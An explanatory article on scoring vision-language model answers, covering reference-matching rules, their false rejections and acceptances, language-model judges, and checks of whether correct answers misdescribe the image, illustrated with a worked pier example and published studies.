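# Scoring Vision-Language Model Answers: Reference Matching, Its Blind Spots, and Rubric-Based Judging

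## The task: scoring a model's answer about an image

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. For example, a traveller might upload a photo of a street sign and ask what it means, or a doctor might upload a chest X-ray and ask whether there is fluid around the lungs. The big general-purpose model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen, all accept images now. Researchers mostly score these models' answers by comparing each one with a stored answer. This method takes few resources and is often good enough, but it marks some correct answers wrong and accepts some answers that describe things the image doesn't show.

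Part of the trouble comes from how the models work. In the design that *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes as standard in recent years, an image encoder turns the picture into numerical vectors, a connector converts those vectors into the form in which a language model receives words, and the language model writes the reply. Many of the newest model families instead train a single network on images and text together. In both designs, the network that writes the reply has learned from a vast amount of text, so it can produce a plausible answer while barely using the picture.

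Visual question answering is the task of answering free-form questions about images. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gave the task its usual form in *VQA*. They paid crowd workers to write three questions for each of about 200,000 photographs, and asked for questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that any person could answer by looking. Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase.

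Those stored answers, which a benchmark treats as correct, are called reference answers, or the ground truth in many papers. Crowd workers are only one source. For MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems, fifty students collected existing questions from textbooks and lecture materials. Li and colleagues report that, for other benchmarks, a language model drafts questions and answers from captions or other text, and people check a sample or all of them. POPE, a widely used benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph, doesn't need anyone to answer its questions because it takes the answers from object labels that annotators had already attached to the photographs for another purpose.

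Some of POPE's "ground truth" labels are wrong or ambiguous. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-label all 500 POPE images. Of the questions whose stored answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous (a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, or a teddy bear labelled as a bear). Of those whose stored answer was "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. With the labels corrected, the model that had ranked first of seventeen on POPE's main measure fell to tenth. A later audit in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one POPE question in ten has a wrong or ambiguous label. That is lower than the 15% or so implied by Neuhaus and Hein's counts, but still enough to affect rankings when the top models are a point apart.

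### Why matching became the default

Reference matching means scoring an answer only by whether it agrees with the reference answer. Agrawal and colleagues openly designed their task around it. They wanted a problem with a well-defined numerical measure, which image captioning lacked. Short answers made this possible, and 89% of the answers they collected for photographs were a single word. A model's answer got full credit if at least three of the ten workers had given exactly that answer. They rejected softer measures of word similarity because those often group together words such as "left" and "right", whose difference usually matters in questions about a picture.

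Comparing two short strings takes almost no computation, and running the same script on the same answers always gives the same score. The score is also hard to dispute, at least for simple questions, because the workers agreed with one another more than 95% of the time on yes/no questions. Human evaluation is the most reliable method, according to Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023) in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, but they also call it expensive and impossible to scale. The scoring method has therefore influenced which questions benchmarks ask. Li and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they surveyed use yes/no or multiple-choice questions because those are the easiest to evaluate.

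Reference matching can allow more variation in wording than a string comparison would, as it does in two recent benchmarks. *WildTableBench* (2026), which asks questions about images of tables, uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to compare answers with the ground truth. GPT-5.2 receives the question, the ground truth, the full response and the final answer extracted from it, but not the image, and is instructed to decide from the extracted answer whenever possible. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) saves the model's written reasoning but scores only the final answer. Both methods are still reference matching, and what a model writes about the image before its answer normally doesn't affect the score.

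### Five answers about a pier

In an invented example, a photograph shows a pier with three moored boats and a sign reading NO DIVING. There are no people and no flag. The question is "Is diving allowed here?" and the reference answer is "no". The match rule, the exact procedure for deciding whether an answer agrees with the reference, takes the first "yes" or "no" that appears as a whole word in the answer and compares it with the reference.

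| | Answer | First "yes" or "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "No. The sign on the pier says NO DIVING." | no | pass |
| B | "Diving is prohibited here." | none | fail |
| C | "No. A lifeguard is waving a red flag." | no | pass |
| D | "No. The sign says NO DIVING, and four boats are moored alongside." | no | pass |
| E | "Yes, the water looks deep." | yes | fail |

The rule is crude, but researchers use similar ones. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, first score yes/no questions about X-rays with a stricter rule, then rescore everything with a permissive one that accepts the first standalone "yes" or "no" anywhere in the output. Even the stricter rule twice picked up a "no" from a report sentence that the model was only quoting. The crude rule could make the same mistake in the pier example.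 If B had read "The sign says NO DIVING", the rule would have passed it because of the "NO" quoted from the sign.

Marking B as a fail was also a choice, because the rule found nothing to compare. VISTA-Bench counts an output with no identifiable final answer as incorrect. Lotfinia and colleagues exclude such outputs from the calculation and rescore them as incorrect only as a check. For the same five answers about the pier, the first method gives three passes out of five, or 60%, and the second gives three out of four, or 75%.

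### False rejection and false acceptance

The rule marks answer B wrong although it is right, which is a false rejection. It passes C although the lifeguard and the flag are made up. This is a false acceptance, which is an answer that the scoring method passes although it is wrong about the image or not based on it. Strictly speaking, D is also a false acceptance because it miscounts the boats, but many people would forgive the error because D got the sign right and the question wasn't about boats.

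False rejections are the better documented of the two. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic answer checkers for text tasks, reports that on mathematics problems, rule-based checkers reject between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average, though at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. False rejections can be more common on questions about images. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to check the meaning of answers that several benchmarks had marked wrong. On ST-VQA, a benchmark about text that appears in photographs, the language model accepted between 28% and 48% of these answers, depending on which model had written them. On one set of chart questions it accepted at most 4%, so the rate of false rejections depends heavily on the kind of question.

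The 99% figure is reassuring about false acceptance only where the final answer is concerned. C counts as a success by that standard because its final answer, "no", is correct. Its error shows up only when someone compares the rest of the sentence with the photograph. Researchers who have made this kind of comparison have found many errors. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. It shows correct answers that rest on invented or mistaken visual details, as well as faithful descriptions that end in a wrong answer, and it found little correspondence between the accuracy of the answers and the faithfulness of the reasoning. For systems that answer questions about long videos, *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) reports that between 42% and 65% of correct answers can be unsupported by the video.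 That range shouldn't be applied to still images, because finding the right ten seconds in a 26-minute film is harder than looking at one photograph.

A wrong reference answer causes both failures, because the scorer rejects correct answers and accepts incorrect ones that match the reference. Scoring errors can distort training as well as model rankings, since developers also use automatic checkers to reward models during training. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points out that a false rejection then penalises the model for behaviour that deserved a reward, while a false acceptance rewards it for a wrong answer.

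### Visual errors and hallucinations

C and D are wrong about the photograph in different ways. D makes a visual error, which means it contradicts something the image shows, in this case the number of boats. Wrong colours, wrong positions and misread signs are also visual errors. C contains a hallucination, a statement about something the image does not show, such as the lifeguard.

Most of the literature uses "hallucination" for both. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, count wrong numbers, colours and spatial relations as hallucinations, along with contradictions of general knowledge such as mistaking the Louvre for an Egyptian pyramid. But some work draws distinctions similar to the narrower split. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) reports that work on text summarisation separates statements that contradict the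 source from statements that nobody can verify from it. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates claims about content absent from the image from mistakes about visible content, because the two may need different remedies. The scoring instructions in *AnE* (2026) even list "visual_error" and "fabricated_entity" as separate labels.

Models seem to invent objects more often than they misdescribe real ones, at least when the questions encourage it. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), 62% of the human-annotated errors were hallucinated objects and 20% were wrong attributes. When asked for the colour of the cat on the desk in a picture without a cat, one model answered that the cat was black.

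The border isn't perfectly sharp, since someone could insist that D has hallucinated a fourth boat. A workable test is whether the picture contains something that the statement describes badly. D describes a row of boats badly, but nothing in the picture matches C even loosely. Answer E fails more simply because its "yes" contradicts the sign, and the depth of the water has no bearing on whether diving is allowed.

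### What the score is for

The main alternative to matching is to judge an answer on several points separately, using a rubric and a judge. A rubric, an idea from educational measurement, is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says the criteria should be explicit, independent of one another and checkable by someone else. Each criterion states one requirement. In the form that *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion instead of a single overall impression.

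A judge is the model or person that applies a match rule or a rubric to an answer. WildTableBench uses GPT-5.2 as the judge, while Mañas and colleagues used crowd workers, who marked answers correct or incorrect.

Which tool is better depends on what claim the score should support. If the claim is about how often the model reaches the right final answer, then A, B, C and D are all correct and the true figure is 80%. The match rule gives 60% only because it fails to count B as correct. The lifeguard in C is irrelevant to this claim. A better match rule would fix the problem, and a rubric would waste money.

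Suppose instead that the claim is about whether the whole response can be trusted, because people will read and act on all of it. Then C must fail. If every statement counts, D fails too, and only A and B pass, for a score of 40%. A judge prompt in *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026) uses this standard. Under it, a correct answer followed by fabricated reasoning may still count as hallucination, but a correct answer alone is not penalized for being short, so B would pass and C might well fail.

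The claim that the model gets its answers from the image is the hardest of these to support, and the five answers can't settle it. A and D quote the sign, which is decent evidence, although NO DIVING is also what one would expect a sign on a pier to say. B might come from reading the sign or from a sensible guess. Guessing often works on questions like this one. In a study by Agrawal and colleagues, people who answered without the photographs still scored 67.6% on the yes/no questions. Lotfinia and colleagues conclude from their X-ray study that "Accuracy does not establish image use", and they test for image use by giving the model a different patient's X-ray and checking whether the answer changes.

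The evaluator has to choose among these claims before collecting answers, because each requires different material. A claim about final answers requires only the short answers and a trustworthy reference. A claim about whole responses requires the full text and a person or model that can check it against the photograph. A claim about seeing requires running the model again on altered images, so saved answers are not enough.

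## Choosing a match rule, and the correct answers it rejects

Even an evaluator who only wants to know how often a model's final answer is right must choose a match rule. A rule that works for yes/no questions can do badly on street names, and one that works for street names can do badly on numbers. The common rules are simple enough to work out by hand, so an evaluator can easily see which wrong answers each one accepts and which right answers it rejects.

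### Rules for words

Exact match gives one point if the answer and the reference are the same string, and zero otherwise. GQA, Stanford's benchmark of questions about photographs, uses this rule. Many evaluators first normalise both strings so that trivial differences don't count. The procedure in VQA's *Results Format Overview* puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, drops "a", "an" and "the", restores missing apostrophes and removes most punctuation. "Three boats." becomes "3 boats", which still doesn't match a reference of "3". In the pier example, exact match rejects all five answers because each is a whole sentence and the reference is just "no".

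Containment passes any answer that includes the reference. It passes A, C and D and fails B, as the first-"yes"-or-"no" rule did. It would also pass "I don't know", since "know" contains the letters "no". Matching only whole words fixes that case, but not "There is no rule against it", which means yes. *MAGIC* (Wu, Seoh and colleagues, 2026) warns that a long response can earn credit because it happens to contain the reference word.

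VQA Accuracy, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced, needs several stored answers to each question. If n of the ten annotators gave the same answer as the model, the score is min(n/3, 1). Suppose that eight annotators answered "no" to the pier question, one "not allowed" and one "yes". A model that answers "no" scores 1. "Not allowed" and "yes" each score 1/3, although "not allowed" is right and "yes" is wrong. "Prohibited" is also right, but it scores 0 because no annotator typed it.

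The official script gives slightly lower scores because it leaves out each annotator in turn and averages the ten results. This makes model scores comparable with human scores, since a person's answer can be compared with only nine others. The lone "yes" is left out in one of the ten rounds, so it scores 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30. An answer that three annotators gave scores 0.90, and full credit requires at least four annotators to have given the answer.

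### Rules for text and numbers

ANLS (average normalised Levenshtein similarity) comes from *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019), which introduced the ST-VQA benchmark. It is meant for answers that a model has to read off the image, where the model may find the right words but misread a letter. The rule counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the answer into the reference, then divides by the length of the longer string. If the result, NL, is below 0.5, the score is 1 − NL. Otherwise the score is 0, on the reasoning that a model that gets half the characters wrong has probably picked the wrong piece of text. If there are several references, the answer receives its highest score against any of them. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) lists ANLS as the official metric for DocVQA and InfographicVQA,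 which ask about documents and infographics.

ANLS measures how accurately a model transcribes text, so it can give a high score to a badly wrong answer. A model that reads 1,250 as 1,350 has one of five characters wrong and scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Reading it as 9,250 also scores 0.8. If a model is asked what a sign on a pier says and answers "NO DRIVING" instead of "NO DIVING", it scores 0.9 because only one of ten characters is wrong.

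For charts, the usual rule accepts a number if it is within 5% of the reference:

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.05

With a reference of 1,250, anything from 1,187.5 to 1,312.5 passes. An answer of 1,350 fails, while 1,300 passes even though ANLS would give it only 0.6. The tolerance makes sense when someone has to estimate the height of an unlabelled bar. It makes much less sense when the chart prints the value, and none at all for years. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that 1995 passes when the reference is 2008. Every year from 1908 to 2108 would pass with that reference.

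*EvoChart* therefore labels each question as strict or flexible, and allows the 5% margin only where the value has to be estimated. *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps that margin for ordinary numbers, requires an exact match for years, multiple-choice letters and true/false answers, and uses ANLS for other text. The plain 5% rule is still widespread. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists ChartQA, PlotQA and several other chart benchmarks and models that apply it, and *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) uses it too. *SketchVL* (2026) includes it in the instructions for a model judge, which must also convert units before calculating the error. Widening the tolerance raises scores, but when *ChartAgent* tried several tolerances on one benchmark, the same system stayed in first place.

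Captions and other long answers need a looser rule, traditionally a word-overlap score. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, compares runs of words in the answer with those in the reference, as *Deep Learning based Visually Rich Document Content Understanding* (2024) explains. Suppose the reference is "three boats moored beside a pier". The caption "four boats moored beside a pier" shares five of its six words and four of its five word pairs with the reference. "Boats are tied up at a jetty" shares two of its seven words and no pairs. The overlap score is much higher for the caption with the wrong count. Agrawal and colleagues rejected BLEU and a similar score, ROUGE, for question answering partly because both agree poorly with human judgments of captions, and partly because a one-word answer has no word pairs to compare.

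### Letting a language model compare the answers

In 2023, Mañas and colleagues used a language model to compare answers with the references. To see what VQA Accuracy was getting wrong, they first collected 400 answers that scored below 0.5 although at least four of five human raters had accepted them, and sorted these answers by hand into nine categories.

| Why the correct answer failed | Share | Example |
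|---|---|---|
| Several different answers are right | 34.25% | sticks for "balance" or "pushing" |
| Too much or too little detail | 27.75% | "pink" or "pink and orange and red" |
| Synonym | 21% | "no entry" or "do not enter" |
| Bad question or generic answer | 18% | "many" sheep |
| The human raters were wrong | 8.25% | |
| Same stem or different formatting | 5.75% | "rectangular" or "rectangle" |
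| Broader or narrower term | 5% | "vegetables" or "carrots" |
| Model answered "unknown" | 3.75% | |
| Question fits several objects | 2% | "billboard" or "street sign" |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some answers must belong to more than one category. Better normalisation would help mainly with stems and formatting, which account for about 6% of the cases. In the largest category, the model's answer and the reference differ in meaning, not just wording, and both are right.

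Their method, LAVE, gives a language model eight worked examples, the question, the reference answers and the answer being scored, but not the image. The language model writes a short justification and then a rating r from 1 to 3, which becomes a score of (r − 1)/2. A rating of 2 is for ambiguous questions and incomplete answers. Before prompting the language model, LAVE discards reference answers that are less than a quarter as common as the most common one. In the pier example, where "no" has eight votes, this removes the stray "yes" but also "not allowed", which have one vote each.

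To test the method, Mañas and colleagues collected human judgments of 22,100 answers, with five raters looking at the image for each. VQA Accuracy had a rank correlation of 60.1 with the human scores, where 100 means that both rank the answers identically. LAVE reached 68.9 with GPT-3.5 and about 65 with a smaller open model. CIDEr, a word-overlap score for captions, reached 63.9, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, reached 31.5.

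The gain came from fewer false rejections. VQA Accuracy gave a low score to 3,601 answers that the raters had accepted (16% of the total) and a high score to only 379 that they had rejected (1.7%). But LAVE also made errors that string matching wouldn't, such as when GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" These errors matter more when the model under test is often wrong. On one weaker model's answers to VQAv2, a widely used benchmark with ten stored answers per question, VQA Accuracy agreed with people slightly better than LAVE (84.9 against 83.6).

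### How often current judges get it wrong

Text-only equivalence judges are now common and usually give a simple right-or-wrong verdict. In *VisionThink*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) use one to reward a vision-language model during training. They leave the image out because they found that language models judged more accurately than vision-language models and hallucinated less, and because text takes less compute to process. They report no misclassifications in 1,000 cases. If those cases were a random sample, the true error rate would very probably be below 0.3%, but they don't describe the sample.

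*MAGIC*, a benchmark of reasoning about photographs, gives a reason for caution about validating a judge on a small sample. People agreed with the text-only judge on every answer in a small random sample, but on 91.5% of all 698 human labels. An evaluator who had seen only the small check would have expected no disagreements, but there were about 59. The difference may not be due to sample size alone, because people in the small check followed the same yes/no protocol as the judge. When Wu and colleagues compared three judges, they agreed with one another 94.2% of the time on average. The judges picked the same top two and bottom two models but ordered some of the models in between differently.

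Another approach is to show the judge a typical wrong answer. *FREAK* (Yin, Liang et al., 2026) uses realistic pictures edited so that one detail contradicts common sense, such as a sofa that faces away from the television. The judge, GPT-5-mini, receives the correct answer and the answer a model would give from habit (here, that the sofa faces the television). It classifies each response as correct, a common-sense error or some other error. It also receives the image but is instructed to decide from the text alone. On samples of 100 to 114 answers from each of thirteen models, it agreed with people 91.1% of the time on the three categories and 95.0% on right versus wrong.

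The average agreement on right versus wrong covers a range from 87.7% for answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro to 99.1% for answers by GLM-4.5V. If the disagreements about Gemini all went the same way, its score would be off by about 12 points. Most models in *FREAK* score between 30% and 43%, so an error of that size could move a model from near the bottom of that range to near the top.

Even for multiple-choice questions, switching from a string rule to a judge can change the ranking. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored the same answers about visual illusions with a text pattern and with a model judge. On motion illusions, Gemini 3 Pro got 69.9% from the pattern and 99.4% from the judge, which moved it ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini, which got 94.9% from both. Presumably many of Gemini's answers were right but didn't fit the pattern. The judge doesn't always give higher scores,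 however, and it cut one small reasoning model's score on colour illusions from 33.1% to 20.7%.

People who check a judge's verdicts have to check both the answers it marked right and the ones it marked wrong. In *IllusionBench+*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed every answer their judge had marked wrong and corrected the mistakes, but they didn't review the answers it had marked right. This removes false rejections and leaves every false acceptance in place, so the review can only raise a model's score.

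Some developers train a model specifically to verify answers. The published tests mostly use text questions, but the task is the same for image questions if the verifier doesn't see the image. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and a trained verifier accepted 78.7%. That is a large improvement, but the test only measures how often correct answers are rejected, so a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%. *AutoVerifier* (2026) reports 93.05% average accuracy across four benchmarks, which is better than earlier verifiers of every type but still means about one verdict in fourteen is wrong. It also criticizes trained verifiers because nobody can read or edit their criteria, whereas a rule is written in the code.

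A match rule can be unreliable even if you can read its code. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, which found that 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. In another audit, two configurations of the same checking library disagreed on about half of a set of rewritten answers, all equivalent to the originals. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

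A compromise is to have a language model reformat the answer and then use a rule to compare it with the reference. *ChartAgent* does this for charts, converting "seven" to 7 before applying the 5% tolerance. People checked the conversions and found only a few errors, in convoluted answers with several numbers.

### When the reference answer is wrong

All these methods assume that the reference is right. ST-VQA stores a single answer to each question, on the grounds that the text in the photograph determines it. As a test, ten people answered a random 1,000 of the questions again, and the majority agreed with the stored answer in 84.1% of cases. The same measure for TextVQA, a similar benchmark with ten answers per question, was 80.3%.

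The creators took 84.1% as evidence of low ambiguity, but it also means that on nearly one question in six, most people didn't give the answer the benchmark treats as correct. Some of these disagreements were probably about wording or detail, so the figure doesn't imply a 16% error rate. One ST-VQA question about a dessert, for example, has both "donut" and "Vegan Donut" as stored answers. Neuhaus and Hein's error rates for POPE are more reliable because their annotators checked the labels directly.

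*Checking the Checkers* gives a similar example from text tasks. One research team collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use them as deliberately bad labels, but 16.4% of them turned out to be correct. They had been marked wrong because either the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check failed.

A better judge can't correct a wrong stored answer. If the stored answer to the pier question were "yes" by mistake, a perfect equivalence judge would pass E and fail the other four. Someone has to look at the image again, and questions on which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer are a good place to start.

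### Why answer C still passes

A good equivalence judge accepts B because "Diving is prohibited here" means "no", so it gives the correct score of 80% for final answers.

But C also passes, and changing the instructions won't make the judge reject only C. The judge's reference is the word "no". A adds a sign, and C adds a lifeguard and a red flag. None of these is in the reference, so the judge can't determine that the sign is real and the lifeguard isn't. It can ignore additions or penalise them, but either way it has to treat A and C alike.

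| Answer | Exact match | Containment | Judge that ignores additions | Judge that penalises additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (real sign) | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| B (no additions) | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| C (invented lifeguard) | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| D (wrong boat count) | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| E (wrong answer) | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Score | 0% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

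Prompts used in research have this problem. The *VisionThink* prompt says an answer to an open-ended question should reflect the reference "without introducing factual inaccuracies", but the judge has nothing to check the facts against. One of the *MAGIC* prompts allows extra details if the essential information matches, but also says to fail an answer that adds unrelated details. A judge could apply either instruction to C.

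A longer reference would help a little. If it mentioned three boats, the judge could catch D. The judge would still miss C unless the reference also stated that there was no lifeguard, and no reference can list everything that a photograph doesn't show. The largest category of false rejections in LAVE has the same cause, because a judge that sees only one of several right answers can't tell the others from wrong ones. Mañas and colleagues tried adding a description of the image to the prompt, but the overall correlation with human judgments barely changed (66.9 against 66.7).

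Matching is the right tool when the answer is short, only one answer is right, and the reply makes no other claims. For example, a model asked "How many boats are moored at the pier?" and told to reply in digits should answer "3", which leaves nothing else to check. Multiple-choice letters, values printed on a chart, and the text of a sign also qualify. Exact match suits the letters and chart values, and edit distance suits the sign text if small misreadings deserve partial credit.

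Asking for short answers has drawbacks, however. Mañas and colleagues object to reshaping a model's answers to suit the references because they think a flawed metric shouldn't influence how people build models. Also, if users will get full sentences, a test of single-digit answers provides little evidence about the rest of what they will read.

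## Finding correct answers that misdescribe the image

Someone has to look at the photograph to tell the real sign in answer A from the invented lifeguard in answer C. An evaluator can add this check to any match rule. The evaluator keeps the full responses for the answers that passed, or for a random sample of them, and splits each response into separate statements. Statements that aren't about the image, such as general knowledge and conclusions, are set aside. A person compares each remaining statement with the image and marks it true or false. The simplest rule is to count the whole description as wrong if any statement is false.

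Checking a sample of the failed answers too gives a four-way table. For the pier, with a judge that accepts B as meaning "no", and assuming that the water really does look deep, the table is:

| | Description right | Description wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | A, B | C, D |
| Answer wrong | E | none |

Half of the correct answers misdescribe the photograph, and 40% of all answers are correct and describe it accurately. Papers report percentages out of the correct answers and out of all answers, and the two are easy to confuse, so it helps to publish the counts.

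Scorers have to decide how to treat B, which describes nothing in the picture beyond the answer itself. Counting its description as right makes sense if the only concern is misleading people, but it also rewards models for saying little. If B is excluded, two of the three remaining correct answers misdescribe the photograph.

The check takes human time, but a modest sample is enough to reveal a large problem. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen passing answers misdescribe the image, the true rate among passing answers is probably between 13% and 29%. Ideally the checker doesn't know which answers passed, since it's tempting to forgive a sloppy description that led to the right answer.

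### GPT-4V on a medical quiz

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early check of this kind in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. They gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, 207 multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge, a diagnostic quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They prompted the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and reason step by step to an answer, in separate sections. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties, then used the journal's answer and explanation to grade each section of GPT-4V's rationale as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

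GPT-4V chose correctly in 81.6% of cases. The physicians managed 77.8% without reference materials, which isn't a statistically significant difference, and 95.2% with them. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct choices came with a flawed rationale. The description of the image was flawed in 27.2% of the correct choices, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. (These add up to more than 35.5% because some rationales had several flaws.)

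About 169 of the 207 answers were correct, but about 60 of those had a flawed rationale. That leaves about 109 answers, or 53% of the total, that were both correct and soundly explained. In one flawed case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, came from the same disease.

Some of the flaws were omissions rather than false statements. The grade "partially correct" covers descriptions that only miss minor details, and the 27.2% appears to include them. An evaluator who mainly cares whether answers mislead people should record omissions separately.

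The bigger weakness is that only one physician graded each question. When Jin and colleagues had a second physician grade 34 of them, agreement was only moderate on the image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and better on the reasoning (0.70). The most striking result therefore depends on the least repeatable grades. Physicians who answered more questions correctly also tended to find more flaws, which suggests that weaker graders missed some. Nobody graded the physicians' own explanations, so there's no human figure to compare with the 35.5%.

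Another study is more favorable to GPT-4V's explanations. In *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked health professionals to compare GPT-4V's explanations with expert-written ones, without telling them the source of each explanation or whether GPT-4V had answered correctly. For the 95 correct answers, they preferred the expert's explanation 19 times and GPT-4V's 15 times, and had no preference 61 times. But they looked for specific errors only in the 55 wrong answers, and found misread images in 42 of them. A preference for an explanation doesn't show that every detail in it is true, so this result is compatible with Jin's.

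### Results for newer models

GPT-4V is now an old model. The closest repeat on newer models is *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026). Two radiologists rated, from 1 to 5, how well each model described the image findings for 94 questions. The paper reports how many descriptions had an average rating of 2.5 or less, but not how many of those came with a correct answer.

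The totals still give a minimum number of correct answers with low-rated descriptions. GPT-5.1 gave 19 wrong answers and 34 low-rated descriptions. Even if all 19 wrong answers had low-rated descriptions, at least 15 correct answers must have had them too. The same subtraction works for the other models.

| Model | Correct answers | Low-rated descriptions | Correct answers with a low-rated description |
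|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 13 | 2 to 13 (2–16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 27 | 8 to 27 (11–36%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 34 | 15 to 34 (20–45%) |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 27.2% for GPT-4V because a description had to be poor, not just incomplete, to score 2.5 or less. Of GPT-5.1's 34 low ratings, ten were for hallucinations, fifteen for describing an abnormality badly, and nine for missing the abnormality or ignoring the images.

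One question was about a pregnant woman with an ovarian cyst that contained a suspicious nodule. All four models in the study correctly chose endometriotic cyst as the diagnosis, so a match rule gives them all full marks. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, which was the main reason to suspect cancer, and GPT-5.1 also put the cyst on the wrong side of the body.

In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) provide enough data to fill in the whole table for everyday objects. They gave models 209 visual puzzles, such as choosing the next picture in a sequence, and told them to describe everything in the image before answering. GPT-5.2 then judged each description against the image and a human-verified reference description. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

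| Model | Both right | Only answer right | Only description right | Both wrong | Correct answers with a failed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 163 | 27 | 16 | 3 | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 156 | 28 | 21 | 4 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 2 | 18 | 14 | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 | 18 | 40 | 61 | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 13 | 43 | 12 | 141 | 77% |

Surprisingly, GPT-4o, the oldest of the three large models, has the fewest correct answers with failed descriptions. The two 2026 models answered more puzzles correctly but also failed the description check more often.

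Judge errors may account for some of these cases. Human annotators disagreed with the judge on 13 of Claude Opus 5's descriptions and 17 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even if all of these were good descriptions that the judge had wrongly failed, and all came with correct answers, 14 real cases would remain for Claude Opus 5 and 11 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gives a cautious lower estimate of 6–7% of the correct answers. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a failed label isn't reliable, since the description may have been adequate.

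The table also shows how well a failed description predicts a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 69% of the puzzles right when its description passed and 23% when its description failed, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Claude Opus 5 got 91% right when its description passed and 90% when its description failed. Either the judge failed Opus for details that didn't matter, or Opus used information from the image that it hadn't written down correctly. Probably both happened.

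### Counting false sentences

Uppaal and colleagues count sentences rather than marking a whole description wrong for one false statement, which would treat a small error like a complete fabrication. Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, first produces its own description of the image, then labels each sentence of a model's reasoning as perception if it describes the image or inference if it draws a conclusion. Only perception sentences can be faithful or unfaithful to the image.

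In one of their examples, a model has to say which of two solutions contains more solute. It writes that solution A has five particles, that solution B has four, and that A therefore has more. The two counts are perception and the conclusion is inference. One of the counts is wrong, so half of the perception sentences are unfaithful. The unfaithful perception rate (UPR) is this fraction calculated over a whole dataset:

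UPR = unfaithful perception sentences / all perception sentences

They tested four reasoning models on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about visual details.

| Model | Accuracy | UPR |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLThinker | 50.7% | 11.8% |
| Ocean-R1 | 41.3% | 8.2% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 35.0% | 8.4% |
| MM-Eureka | 30.7% | 6.9% |

The most accurate model also had the highest rate of false perception sentences, and the least accurate had the lowest. A ranking by accuracy can therefore be nearly the reverse of a ranking by faithfulness. The comparison covers only four models, all trained from the same base model, so it doesn't show that accuracy and false perception generally rise together.

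The share of responses with a false perception sentence can be higher than the UPR because most responses contain several perception sentences. If each response had three and errors were independent, a UPR of 8.4% would mean that 23% of responses contain at least one false sentence. The real share is probably lower because errors cluster (one response had eight). The UPR also combines responses with correct and incorrect answers, so it can't replace the four-way table.

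To check the judge, two of the paper's authors annotated 300 responses by hand. The judge's counts of perception sentences correlated closely with theirs (0.93, where 1 is perfect), but its counts of unfaithful sentences correlated less well (0.69, and only 0.56 on the science questions). Because these correlations compare counts, a judge and a person who each marked one sentence as unfaithful would agree perfectly even if they marked different sentences. The check supports comparing UPRs across large sets of responses more than it supports trusting the judge about a particular sentence.

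### When answers and explanations agree

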